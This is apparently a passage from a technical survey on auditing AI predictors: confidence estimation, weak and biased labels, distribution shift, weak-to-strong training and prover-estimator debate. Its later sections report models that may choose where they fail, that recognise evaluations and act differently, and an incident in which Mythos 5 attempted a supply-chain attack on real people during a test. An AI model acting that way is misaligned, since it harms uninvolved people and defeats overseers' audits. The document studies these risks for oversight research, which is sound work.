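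The method requires access to the model's chain of thought, which only has to correlate with the errors, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues also point out that their scores aren't used to train the model, so the scores give it no incentive to disguise its reasoning. They could have shown the reasoning to the model that produces the initial score instead, but that score would then have needed recalibrating by topic.

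### Predicting when a closed model is right

Clients of closed models usually see little more than the answers, but most will have labelled some answers to test the model before using it. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) reuse those labels in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*. For each new question, they find the 20 most similar labelled questions and record which ones the model answered correctly. A logistic regression or random forest then combines these records with existing confidence scores to predict whether the new answer is right.

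The tests covered three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on four sets of questions. How well a score separates right answers from wrong ones was measured by the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. On questions that people had typed into Google, this probability was 0.715 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence and 0.774 for the small classifier. The classifier did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, gave similar results.

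Part of this gain came from inputs that take a lot of compute to produce. For each question, Mbacke and colleagues sampled 20 extra answers and measured how much those answers disagreed. Without these measurements, the figure for the Google questions was 0.735.

Temperature scaling, a much simpler correction that divides the log-odds by one fitted number, was often enough for calibration. On the Google questions, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.322 to 0.016, while the classifier reduced it to 0.029. It did at least as well as the classifier in half of the 12 combinations. It did much worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it left a gap of 0.183 for GPT-4.1 and the classifier left 0.040.

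### Recent models and the tasks tested

Small auditors still find systematic errors in fairly recent language models, at least in the models' confidence scores. The evidence covers questions with short, checkable answers and choices between two responses. Fedorova and colleagues also report an improvement in detecting unsafe responses. But none of these studies corrected one of the strongest models of late 2026, and none included long tasks, such as writing a large program, where the result can be partly right.

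A more accurate model does not necessarily leave less for an auditor to find. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), random forests often had lower overall error than a linear model but more bias in subgroups. Language models also have simple patterns of subgroup bias. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. When a question had more correct answers, the models were right more often but their measured confidence was lower, because different correct answers were counted as disagreement. A test that picks out questions with several correct answers would expose this error.

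An auditor that searches through many groups will find some patterns by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a check called JANUS. It compares the model's error rates on examples with and without each property in a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the input is long. Then it shuffles each property's values among the examples and repeats the comparison to estimate how large a difference chance alone can produce.

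On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search method called SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues had chosen to test. SliceLine's groups may still be real, since the two methods may not have examined the same groups. Testing SliceLine's groups on fresh data would show whether their error rates are in fact high.

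### A much stronger auditor, without labels

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reversed the usual roles by having a frontier language model audit much simpler predictors. Liu and Yang trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. In some copies the predicted risk was too low for a subgroup, in some a known risk factor had the opposite effect, and in some the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary value of an input such as age.

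OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the 8 clean and 24 flawed models three times each. It could enter data for any invented patient into a model and see the predicted risk, but it had no patient records or outcomes, so it could not compute residuals. The prompt described the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws, but they gave it a search procedure and a list of established risk factors, both of which GPT-6 Astra had to come up with itself.

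GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but minor. For example, models built from decision trees have small steps everywhere, and GPT-6 Astra listed hundreds of them. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model, and 21 of the 24 runs on clean models listed at least one problem. The ranking was more useful than the full list, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

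The auditor's strength therefore improved flexibility more than detection. GPT-6 Astra worked without labels, used general medical knowledge to recognize reversed effects, and wrote formulas that closely reproduced the models' predictions, though with a median of 128 terms. No one has tested whether it would find a kind of flaw that the prompt doesn't describe.

A small auditor with outcomes could probably have found the underpredicted subgroups too, though Liu and Yang did not try one. The planted flaw would lower a risk of 60% to about 36%. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the patients, that is a violation of about 0.024, which would pass an audit at α = 0.05. But with the 7,578 test patients whose outcomes were known, the sampling error for one such group is only about 0.002, so an audit with a stricter tolerance could detect the flaw. Outcomes would also reveal if a model's risks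 were slightly too low for everyone, which queries can't show because the predictions would still look consistent with each other.

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training outcomes, the share rose to 33%. A simple regression scan reached 30% after the same check.

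## Auditing with weak labels and changing data (2022–2026)

An audit compares a predictor's outputs with labels. Its guarantees assume that the labels are correct and that the audit sample comes from the population where the client will use the predictor. Many clients can't meet both conditions. Their labels may be hurried human judgments or another model's answers, and the population may have changed since the data was collected.

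### How biased labels damage a good predictor

Suppose the auditor sees a recorded label z instead of the true label y. Let b(x) be the bias of the records, meaning the average of z − y for input x. Then for any test c,

E[c(x) · (z − f(x))] = E[c(x) · (y − f(x))] + E[c(x) · b(x)]

The audit measures the left side. If f is perfect, the first term on the right is zero, and the audit counts the bias of the records as predictor error. Corrections then continue until the left side is close to zero for every test, so the predictor acquires whatever part of the bias the tests can detect.

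For example, suppose a fifth of a lender's applicants are self-employed, 70% of them repay, and the predictor correctly forecasts 0.7 for them. But the lender's records count many late payers as defaulters, so only 40% of the self-employed appear to repay. The measured violation is 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06, so the predictor fails the audit at α = 0.05. Correcting the forecast to 0.4 raises the true squared error by 0.2 · 0.3² = 0.018. The squared error measured against the records falls by the same amount, so the audit looks like a success. Proposition 1 of Kim and colleagues doesn't help, because with these labels it limits disagreement with the records, not with the truth.

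A full correction replaces the predictor's bias in a group with the bias of the labels, so it helps only in groups where the labels are less biased than the predictor. A weak supervisor can therefore make a better model worse in groups where the labels are more biased, and the weak labels alone aren't enough to identify those groups.

Labelling errors are harmless to a large audit if they cancel out within every group, but even random errors usually don't. If a clerk reverses 10% of all labels at random, a group in which 90% repay appears to have a repayment rate of 82%, and a group in which 10% repay appears to have a rate of 18%. The corrections then pull forecasts towards 1/2. A lender who knows the clerk's error rate can undo this bias by replacing z with (z − 0.1)/0.8, which gives the right average in every group.

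### Labels that are weak in a known way

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* extends this idea to many kinds of incomplete labels. For each kind, a formula gives the violation from data the client has, if the client knows certain facts about how the data arose.

One case is a random sample of people known to have label 1, plus a random sample of everyone without labels. A lender might have a list of some past customers who repaid and no outcomes for anyone else. Let π be the share of the whole population with label 1. Then

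E[c(x) · (y − f(x))] = π · E[c(x) | y = 1] − E[c(x) · f(x)]

because cases with label 0 add nothing to the average of c(x) · y. Suppose that 60% of all applicants repay, and that people under thirty are 25% of the repayers and 20% of all applicants. Then 15% of applicants are young repayers. If the average forecast for young people is 0.6, the forecasts imply only 12%, so the violation is 0.03.

The lender has to know π. An error in π changes any calculated violation by at most the same amount, but that can be enough to cause an unnecessary correction. If the lender wrongly believes that 70% of applicants repay, it calculates a violation of 0.055, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 even though the true violation doesn't. The list also has to be a random sample of repayers. If older customers are more likely to be on it, the formula will underestimate how often young people repay.

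An auditor can even work without individual labels. Suppose that 80% of applicants at one branch repay and 20% at another, and that repayers are alike at both branches, as are defaulters. If a group makes up a share q₁ of applicants at the first branch and q₂ at the second, its share among repayers is (0.8q₁ − 0.2q₂)/0.6. The formula divides by the difference between the two repayment rates, here 0.6, so errors in those rates matter more when the rates are close. If both rates are off by 0.01, the resulting error in an estimated violation is at most about 0.07 for rates of 80% and 20%, and 0.4 for rates of 55% and 45%.

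In a third setting, the client has only examples with label 1, each with a confidence r(x), the probability that an input like it has label 1. The violation is then π times the average of c(x) · (1 − f(x)/r(x)) over these examples. If f equals r everywhere, the computed violation is zero for every test, even if both are wrong. The audit therefore measures disagreement with the source of the confidences, which is the true violation only if that source is perfect.

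The experiments compared these estimates with estimates from true labels, using four sets of records and six types of predictor. Estimates from weak labels without confidences were mostly close to those from true labels. Estimates that used confidences sometimes differed noticeably, probably because they included the errors of another model, a random forest. Corrections based on weak labels could also reduce the true violations, even for predictors trained on clean labels. On photographs and online comments, where the predictors were larger networks, correcting with weak labels improved calibration without a large loss of accuracy.

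These conditions were favorable because the researchers created the weak labels by hiding true ones and calculated π from the hidden labels, which gave the formulas nearly exact inputs. A client with real weak labels would have to estimate those inputs. The approach helps little when the labels come from a language model whose mistakes follow no known rule.

### Keeping corrupted data from affecting other groups

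Multiaccuracy can limit how much bad labels in one group affect predictions for other groups, even when nobody knows how the labels went wrong. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, call a learning algorithm multigroup robust if changing its training data changes the average prediction in each group by about as much as the data in that group changed, and no more.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an algorithm predicts either 1 for everyone or 0 for everyone, whichever fits the data better. If the labels are almost evenly split, changing a few of them in one small group can reverse the prediction for the entire population.

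Multiaccuracy prevents this by tying each group's average prediction to that group's own labels. Suppose we train one predictor on clean data and another on data with corrupted labels, and both are multiaccurate on their own training data with tolerance ε. If the corruption doesn't affect a group's labels, both predictors must match the same labels there, so their contributions to the multiaccuracy formula for that group can differ by at most 2ε.

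Turning this into a guarantee for the whole population is harder, because an adversary may have chosen which labels to corrupt after seeing the data. Hu and colleagues therefore reuse the whole training set in every round of correction instead of drawing fresh batches. They show that the guarantee holds with enough data, because a limited number of simple corrections can produce only a limited number of predictors. They also prove a converse result that, under mild conditions, any multigroup robust algorithm that gets the overall average right must be multiaccurate.

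In an experiment on census data, Hu and colleagues changed the labels of a growing share of white men from low to high income. The predictions of a logistic regression and a small neural network became more biased for groups whose labels hadn't changed, including white women and black men. Correcting the predictors on the same corrupted data kept the violations in those groups close to zero and left accuracy about the same. Even without correction, no violation was much above 0.02, so all of these predictors would have passed an audit at α = 0.05.

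The group with the corrupted labels gets no protection. But if a supervisor is unreliable on tax law and reliable on medicine, its mistakes will affect a model's confidence on tax questions and not on medical ones, as long as the tests in C distinguish the two subjects.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization is a different way for a weak model to improve a strong one. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained strong language models on labels from weaker models, and the strong models consistently outperformed the weaker ones. The strong model may already have the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the truth may be easier for it to learn than the weak model's mistakes. The AI company Anthropic has since used its Claude models to search for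 better ways to do this kind of training.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits on how much the strong model can gain. They measure error and disagreement by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let D be the disagreement between the weak model and the strong model after training. Then

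|(error of the strong model) − (error of the weak model)| ≤ K · √D

for some constant K. The strong model can therefore do much better than the weak one only if the two still disagree, yet the training tries to reduce their disagreement. A strong model that copies its supervisor perfectly copies all its errors.

A similar bound holds for calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, the two models' calibration errors differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)). If D is 0.01, roughly the divergence between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.57, the errors differ by at most 0.1. A strong model that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too.

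Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels has a lower squared error than the weak model, by at least the squared difference between the two models that remains after training. This holds if training finds the best fit in a set of models that contains the truth and every average of its members. For example, if the weak model's squared error is 0.10 and the remaining squared difference is 0.03, the strong model's squared error is at most 0.07. Yao and colleagues extend this result to a version of KL divergence, with an added assumption about the models' confidence.

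They tested the classification bounds with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older language models, by having the models predict which of two replies people had preferred as less harmful. As the supervisor improved, the strong model did better, but its calibration error first fell and then rose. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

The main difference between the two methods is that multiaccuracy auditing needs a few true labels and weak-to-strong generalization needs none. An auditor can be weak because it only proposes corrections, which are then checked against the true labels. Weak-to-strong generalization trains the strong model on the weak model's answers, so success depends on the strong model not learning the weak model's mistakes.

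Replacing the true labels in an audit with weak ones would lose the advantages of both methods. A strong model that has learned to ignore its weak supervisor's mistakes disagrees with the supervisor systematically. An audit that used the supervisor's labels would search for those disagreements and remove them.

Weak labels are still useful in an audit alongside some true ones. For any weak label z,

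E[c(x) · (y − f(x))] = E[c(x) · (z − f(x))] + E[c(x) · (y − z)]

The client can estimate the first term on the right from any number of cheap weak labels, and needs true labels only for the second. If the weak labels are right 95% of the time, y − z has a variance of at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.25 for an ordinary residual, so the client may need only about a fifth as many true labels for the same precision. This saving shrinks and eventually disappears as the weak labels get worse.

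### How poor the labels are for judging research

Lenders eventually learn whether a loan was repaid, but expert opinion may be the best label available for the quality of a research proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by a language model.

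At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. Some of the initial disagreement was substantive, but some came from misreading a proposal. Including comparisons between proposals written for different questions, and keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, raised estimated agreement to 77%.

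A simple model can estimate researchers' accuracy from how often they agree. The model assumes that one proposal in each pair is better, and that two researchers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. Under these assumptions, 53% agreement means that each researcher is right 62% of the time, and 77% agreement means 87%. If researchers share the same misconceptions, their accuracy is lower than these estimates.

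Only 92 pairs remained after filtering. Based on the times in the paper, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' work, or roughly an hour per label. With 92 labels, the standard error of one average residual is about 0.05, which is too large to check even one test at α = 0.05. Multiaccuracy over the 63 million groups in the earlier example requires thousands of labels.

Language models can supply labels much more cheaply, but so far their labels have not been good. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. These included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

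Some of the models' mistakes were also systematic, the kind an audit passes on to the predictor. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, but this comparison included only 18 pairs.

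For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and planted a flaw in a copy of each, so that they would know the better version without relying on preferences. They made 1,858 pairs and estimate that 86% are valid. Opus 5 picked the sound version 77.9% of the time, but models tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. If such a model supplied the labels, an auditor that could detect specific-looking proposals would make the predictor overrate them.

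Labels are much easier to get for research with a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models fixed research problems and let them design a series of experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). A client could audit a model's forecasts of such scores in the usual way. Labels are scarce mainly for judgments about which research is worth doing.

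### Moving to a new population

Even perfect labels can come from the wrong population. Suppose a lender audits its predictor in one city and then opens a branch in another. Let P be the old population and Q the new one, and let the density ratio w(x) be how many times more common x is in Q than in P. If applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay in both cities, then

E_Q[y − f(x)] = E_P[w(x) · (y − f(x))]

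This holds because weighting each old applicant by w(x) reproduces the new population. The right side is the quantity in the definition of multiaccuracy, with w as the test. If w never exceeds W and C contains w/W (dividing by W keeps the test between −1 and 1), the average forecast in the new city is off by at most Wα.

In 2022, Michael Kim, Christoph Kern and others used this fact to show that a multiaccurate predictor can give nearly unbiased averages in many populations that nobody specified in advance. The usual alternative reweights the old data separately for each new population, which requires data from that population. A hospital network could instead correct a predictor once and use it to estimate average outcomes at many other hospitals.

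The guarantee weakens as the populations become more different. If people under thirty are 10% of applicants in the old city and 40% in the new one, w is 4 for them and 2/3 for everyone else. At α = 0.05, the average forecast in the new city could be off by 0.2. Reducing that error to 0.05 requires α = 0.0125 and about sixteen times as many labels.

The result also covers only the average over the whole new population. To cover self-employed applicants in the new city, C would have to contain the product of w and the indicator for being self-employed. If a recession makes applicants with the same file riskier, the equation no longer holds, so no audit of old data is enough. The equation also assumes that f stays the same, so it does not apply to systems that behave differently when tested.

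### One correction for many populations

*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* shows that one predictor can work for many populations without giving noisier estimates than a predictor tuned for a single population. Ridge boosting takes any initial predictor and corrects it once by fitting a kernel ridge regression to the residuals. If a target population's density ratio is in the class of functions defined by the kernel, the resulting estimate of that population's average has low bias. With a large sample, it also has the smallest variance that any well-behaved unbiased method can achieve for that population.

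The standard correction for a single known population takes the average forecast in the new population and adds the average of ŵ(x) · (y − f(x)) over the old data, where ŵ is an estimate of the density ratio. Ridge boosting produces the same kind of corrected average without calculating ŵ separately. It corrects each forecast by adding a weighted sum of the old residuals. Averaging the corrected forecasts over the new population gives each old residual an overall weight, and these weights are in effect an estimate of the density ratio.

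A client can therefore correct the predictor once and still get valid confidence intervals for each population. The class of shifts can be large and can include, for example, any shift whose density ratio is a weighted sum of the features in a language model's last layer. But the guarantee covers averages and similar summaries, not the accuracy of individual forecasts.

### When the data keep changing

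An audit of past data can also miss changes over time. Suppose every label is 1 in the first half of a year and 0 in the second half. A constant forecast of 1/2 is right on average over the year but off by 1/2 every day.

Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan (2026), in *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning*, correct forecasts continuously so that they are unbiased over shorter periods too. Their method keeps two weights for each test, one for forecasts that are too low and one for forecasts that are too high. Each time a new input arrives, it does the following:

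1. Choose the forecast that keeps the weighted sum of the violations as low as possible in the worst case over labels.
2. When the true label arrives, raise the weights of the violations that the forecast made worse.
3. Move all the weights slightly towards equality.

The last step lets the method adapt. Without it, a test that has shown no violation for months can end up with almost no weight, and the method will react slowly when that test starts to matter. The first step needs a safeguard because, if the forecast only had to limit violations, the best choice would nearly always be 0 or 1, depending on the direction of recent errors. Kaur and colleagues therefore also require the corrected forecasts to be about as accurate as the original ones.

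They tested the method on hourly forecasts of whether electricity demand at a US utility would exceed 150 megawatts, with groups defined by temperature. Over a year, the weekly average violation stayed close to zero, but it was often much larger without the third step. In this and their other experiments, including predictions of reoffending, the method did better than an earlier proposal that adds a separate test for every possible time period. Methods for online multicalibration were slower to remove simple group biases, even though multicalibration is the stronger condition.

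The method depends on getting true labels soon after each forecast. A utility knows within the hour how much electricity its customers used, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

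## Predictors that may choose where they err (2018–2026)

Wrong labels and changing populations are usually accidents, but someone could also deliberately build a predictor that fails. Kim and colleagues' guarantee requires no assumptions about where f0 came from, so it applies even if an adversary designed f0 to misjudge a protected group while appearing accurate and fair overall.

Suppose a vendor wants a lender to reject the best applicants from a community that makes up 20% of all applicants. Half of the community's members have an 80% chance of repaying and the other half have a 20% chance, and the vendor swaps the two forecasts. The community's average forecast is still correct at 50%, and the lender still approves half of its members, so checking averages or approval rates does not reveal the swap. But the stronger half makes up 10% of all applicants and its forecasts are too low by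 0.6, so a test that equals 1 on this half and 0 elsewhere gives a violation of 0.06. A test that also equals −1 on the weaker half gives 0.12. If the auditor can learn either test, the predictor fails the audit at α = 0.05 and the corrections reduce the error, regardless of the vendor's intent.

The guarantee holds against an adversary because the proof that the corrections must stop doesn't depend on why an error exists.

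### What the guarantee takes for granted

The definition requires the predictor f0 to be a fixed function, with one number f0(x) for each input x. The vendor has to settle all these numbers before the client draws the audit sample. If the vendor already knows the audit cases, good results on them are no evidence about other cases.

An audit also misses errors whose pattern looks random to every test in C. This is less of a problem for discrimination than for other kinds of sabotage, because someone who wants to harm a particular community has to place the errors on that community, while someone who only wants the predictor to fail somewhere can choose from many more patterns. An audit will detect the errors on the community if C includes a test for it and the harm is large enough.

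The guarantee covers averages over the audited distribution, so it gives no protection to kinds of input missing from that distribution and little to very rare kinds.

### What rare failures cost

A predictor can pass with a bias of up to α/γ in a group with share γ. To limit the bias to 0.1 in a group that makes up one in 10,000 applicants, the client therefore needs α = 0.00001. Under Kim and colleagues' general bound, the number of labels required is of order 1/α², which is ten billion here, multiplied by a factor for the richness of C. Their paper doesn't include a case like this, so these figures are only illustrative.

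A client who already suspects one group needs far fewer cases. A million random cases contain about 100 members of that group. The average of their residuals has a standard error of about 0.05 at most, which is just small enough to notice a bias of 0.1.

Much of the gap comes from the general bound, which Kim and colleagues did not try to optimize. It allows for tests that are large everywhere, whereas a test for a tiny group is zero for nearly everyone and adds little noise to the average. The 2017 bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accounts for group size and is of order log|C|/(β²γ), where β is the permitted bias within a group.

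| What the client does | Labels, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Uses the general bound, before the factor for C | 10,000,000,000 |
| Checks 63 million listed groups, using the 2017 bound | 18,000,000 |
| Checks one known group in a random sample | 1,000,000 |
| Checks one known group in a sample drawn from it | 100 |

The last row shows the benefit of targeted sampling. If the client can recognize members of the group from the input alone, the client can screen a million unlabelled files and pay for only 100 labels. Raising the group's share of the audit sample to 10% also helps the correction procedure, because α = 0.01 is then strict enough and 1/α² falls from ten billion to ten thousand. But a sample has room for only ten separate groups of that size, and targeting can't help with a failure that nobody suspects.

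Random testing can at least put an upper bound on how often an unsuspected failure occurs. If n random cases contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million random cases with no failures. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the problem of finding better ways to estimate the probability of rare failures, including ways that don't rely on sampling.

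### Failures at random and failures by choice

Results in learning theory usually guarantee success on all but a small fraction of cases and treat the remaining failures as random. The Institute's alignment team points out that, in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model might control which cases it fails on.

A system that chooses where it errs can do much more harm than one with the same error rate whose mistakes fall at random. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 1,000 of them critical, and gets 0.1% wrong. A mistake does 1 unit of harm on an ordinary decision and 1,000 units on a critical one. If the 1,000 mistakes fall at random, about one hits a critical decision and the total harm is about 2,000 units. If they all fall on critical decisions, the total is a million units.

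Multiaccuracy is a partial answer because it limits the bias in every group in C as well as overall. If the critical decisions form such a group, errors in the same direction can produce a bias of at most α/γ there. But γ is 0.001 in this example, so at α = 0.05 every critical decision could still be wrong. Limiting the bias to 0.1 requires α = 0.0001. If no test in C picks out the critical decisions, this limit doesn't apply to them.

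A model that can tell an audit from ordinary use is even harder to certify. Its output depends on both x and whether it treats the situation as a test, so it is not a single function f(x), and the certificate covers only its behavior under test. In one pre-release test by the Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model may consider this possibility without acting on it, but Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that frontier systems sometimes behave differently when they suspect an evaluation.

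For some predictors, a client can remove the difference between test and use by auditing forecasts made in ordinary business. A lender, for example, can save every forecast, wait for the outcomes, and then audit a random sample. Multiaccuracy Boost can run on these records because it needs only the initial forecast for each labelled case. The predictor made the forecasts before anyone selected the sample, so the selection can't have influenced them. However, this approach finds an error only after the lender has acted on it, which is tolerable if the error is a biased forecast but not if it causes a disaster.

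### When the system is an agent

An audit of this kind corrects a number, which is all that a lender who buys forecasts is paying for. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, can also give numbers, such as the probability that a planned action is safe. An audit can correct that probability, but the correction doesn't change the agent's aims or its next action.

A model's actions can contradict its answers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, against real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked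 in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

An audit of those answers would have found nothing to correct, because the answers were right. The residuals can average zero for every test in C even when the agent's actions are harmful.

A client can still use a corrected risk estimate to block dangerous actions or send them to a person for review. But blocking some actions may lead the agent to propose others, and the certificate covers only the kinds of action in the audit sample.

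The agent's own choices can cause a similar problem. An agent that picks plans by their forecasts, like a doctor who picks treatments, needs those forecasts to be calibrated as well as multiaccurate. Even calibration over all plans is not enough if the agent also uses information the forecasts leave out, because the plans it chooses may then differ from others with the same forecast.

### A second strong model to help the judge

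An audit needs true labels, and nobody may be able to supply them directly for an agent's most complex work. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, is one way to address this problem. Two strong AI systems argue about an answer and break the dispute into smaller ones until a person can judge what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version first released in 2025 that relies on outcome indistinguishability.

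Their protocol addresses a weakness of earlier debates, in which a dishonest debater could split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody could find the false one. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two huge primes isn't prime. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and assert that each range contains no factor. Exactly one assertion is false, but the opponent can't show which, because finding it would help to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

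In the new protocol, one system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to judge how likely its parts are to be true. A debate has these steps:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
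3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover gains if these new probabilities imply an error in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the next question, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. In the last round, a person judges a small piece of evidence, and that judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

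The prover also earns a small reward if its first answer matches an answer drawn at random from the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in the later rounds.

With the ten ranges, the estimator can predict that exactly one assertion is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The whole argument is then certainly wrong, although each part is 90% likely to be true. To gain much, the prover would have to pick a part where the estimator is far off, but it can't locate the false assertion either. The part it picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error is at most 0.01.

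The estimator's probabilities therefore only have to be indistinguishable from the truth to the prover, on average over questions. The proof constructs such an estimator much as an audit corrects a predictor. It starts from equal probabilities and adjusts them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the true answers, and the number of adjustments is again limited. The construction is impractical because each adjustment uses the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it has to be found by training. AISI lists as an open problem whether natural assumptions would allow a faster construction.

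This debate reverses the roles of an audit, in which a weak auditor with true labels tests a strong predictor. Here the strong prover tests the estimator, and the weak human judge decides only the last, small question.

### What the debate result assumes

The main theorem assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can change with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An argument that needs ten subclaims to be true at once has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a conclusion based on the majority has ρ = 4. The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly,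 and three of the researchers found and corrected the error for the July 2026 revision.

Under these conditions, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that answers only a fraction a of questions correctly earns at most a/ρ^(d+1) plus a small term. Training for reward should therefore favor correct answers if it reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds nearly as well as possible to the prover.

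The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so each round has to have few subclaims.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, ρ^(d+1) is 4,096. To guarantee correct answers on 95% of questions, the theorem also requires that the honest prover can answer the subclaims and that the argument is stable, with each condition failing on at most about two questions in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how strict these conditions would need to be for real systems.

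The protocol may reject a correct argument if it is unstable, but a dishonest prover still gains no advantage. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending such steps to a proof-checking program and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Human error can still undermine the result, since the theorem assumes the final human judgment is correct. AISI lists systematic human error as a major open problem for debate, much as biased labels are for an audit. The guarantee is also an average over questions, which in the example allows mistakes on any 5% of them, so AISI's warning about failures that a model might control applies to debate too.

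### How much access an auditor needs

Multiaccuracy auditing treats the predictor as a black box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that querying a system is not enough to audit it rigorously. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can in general guarantee anything about the system. A multiaccuracy certificate is consistent with this, because it depends on the assumptions of a fixed predictor and a known distribution, and limits only average errors that the auditor can detect.

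Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal values and train it further. This makes it easier to search for rare failures and for harmful abilities that ordinary queries don't reveal. It can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for signs of this. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal values whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers. But the classifier is itself a small auditor, and a stronger one might still find a difference.

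Casper and colleagues also call for access to training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, from which an auditor can learn where to look. This could help with rare failures, where the work an audit takes depends heavily on whether the auditor knows which group to examine. To prevent leaks, auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers without copying the model, or work at the developer's site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

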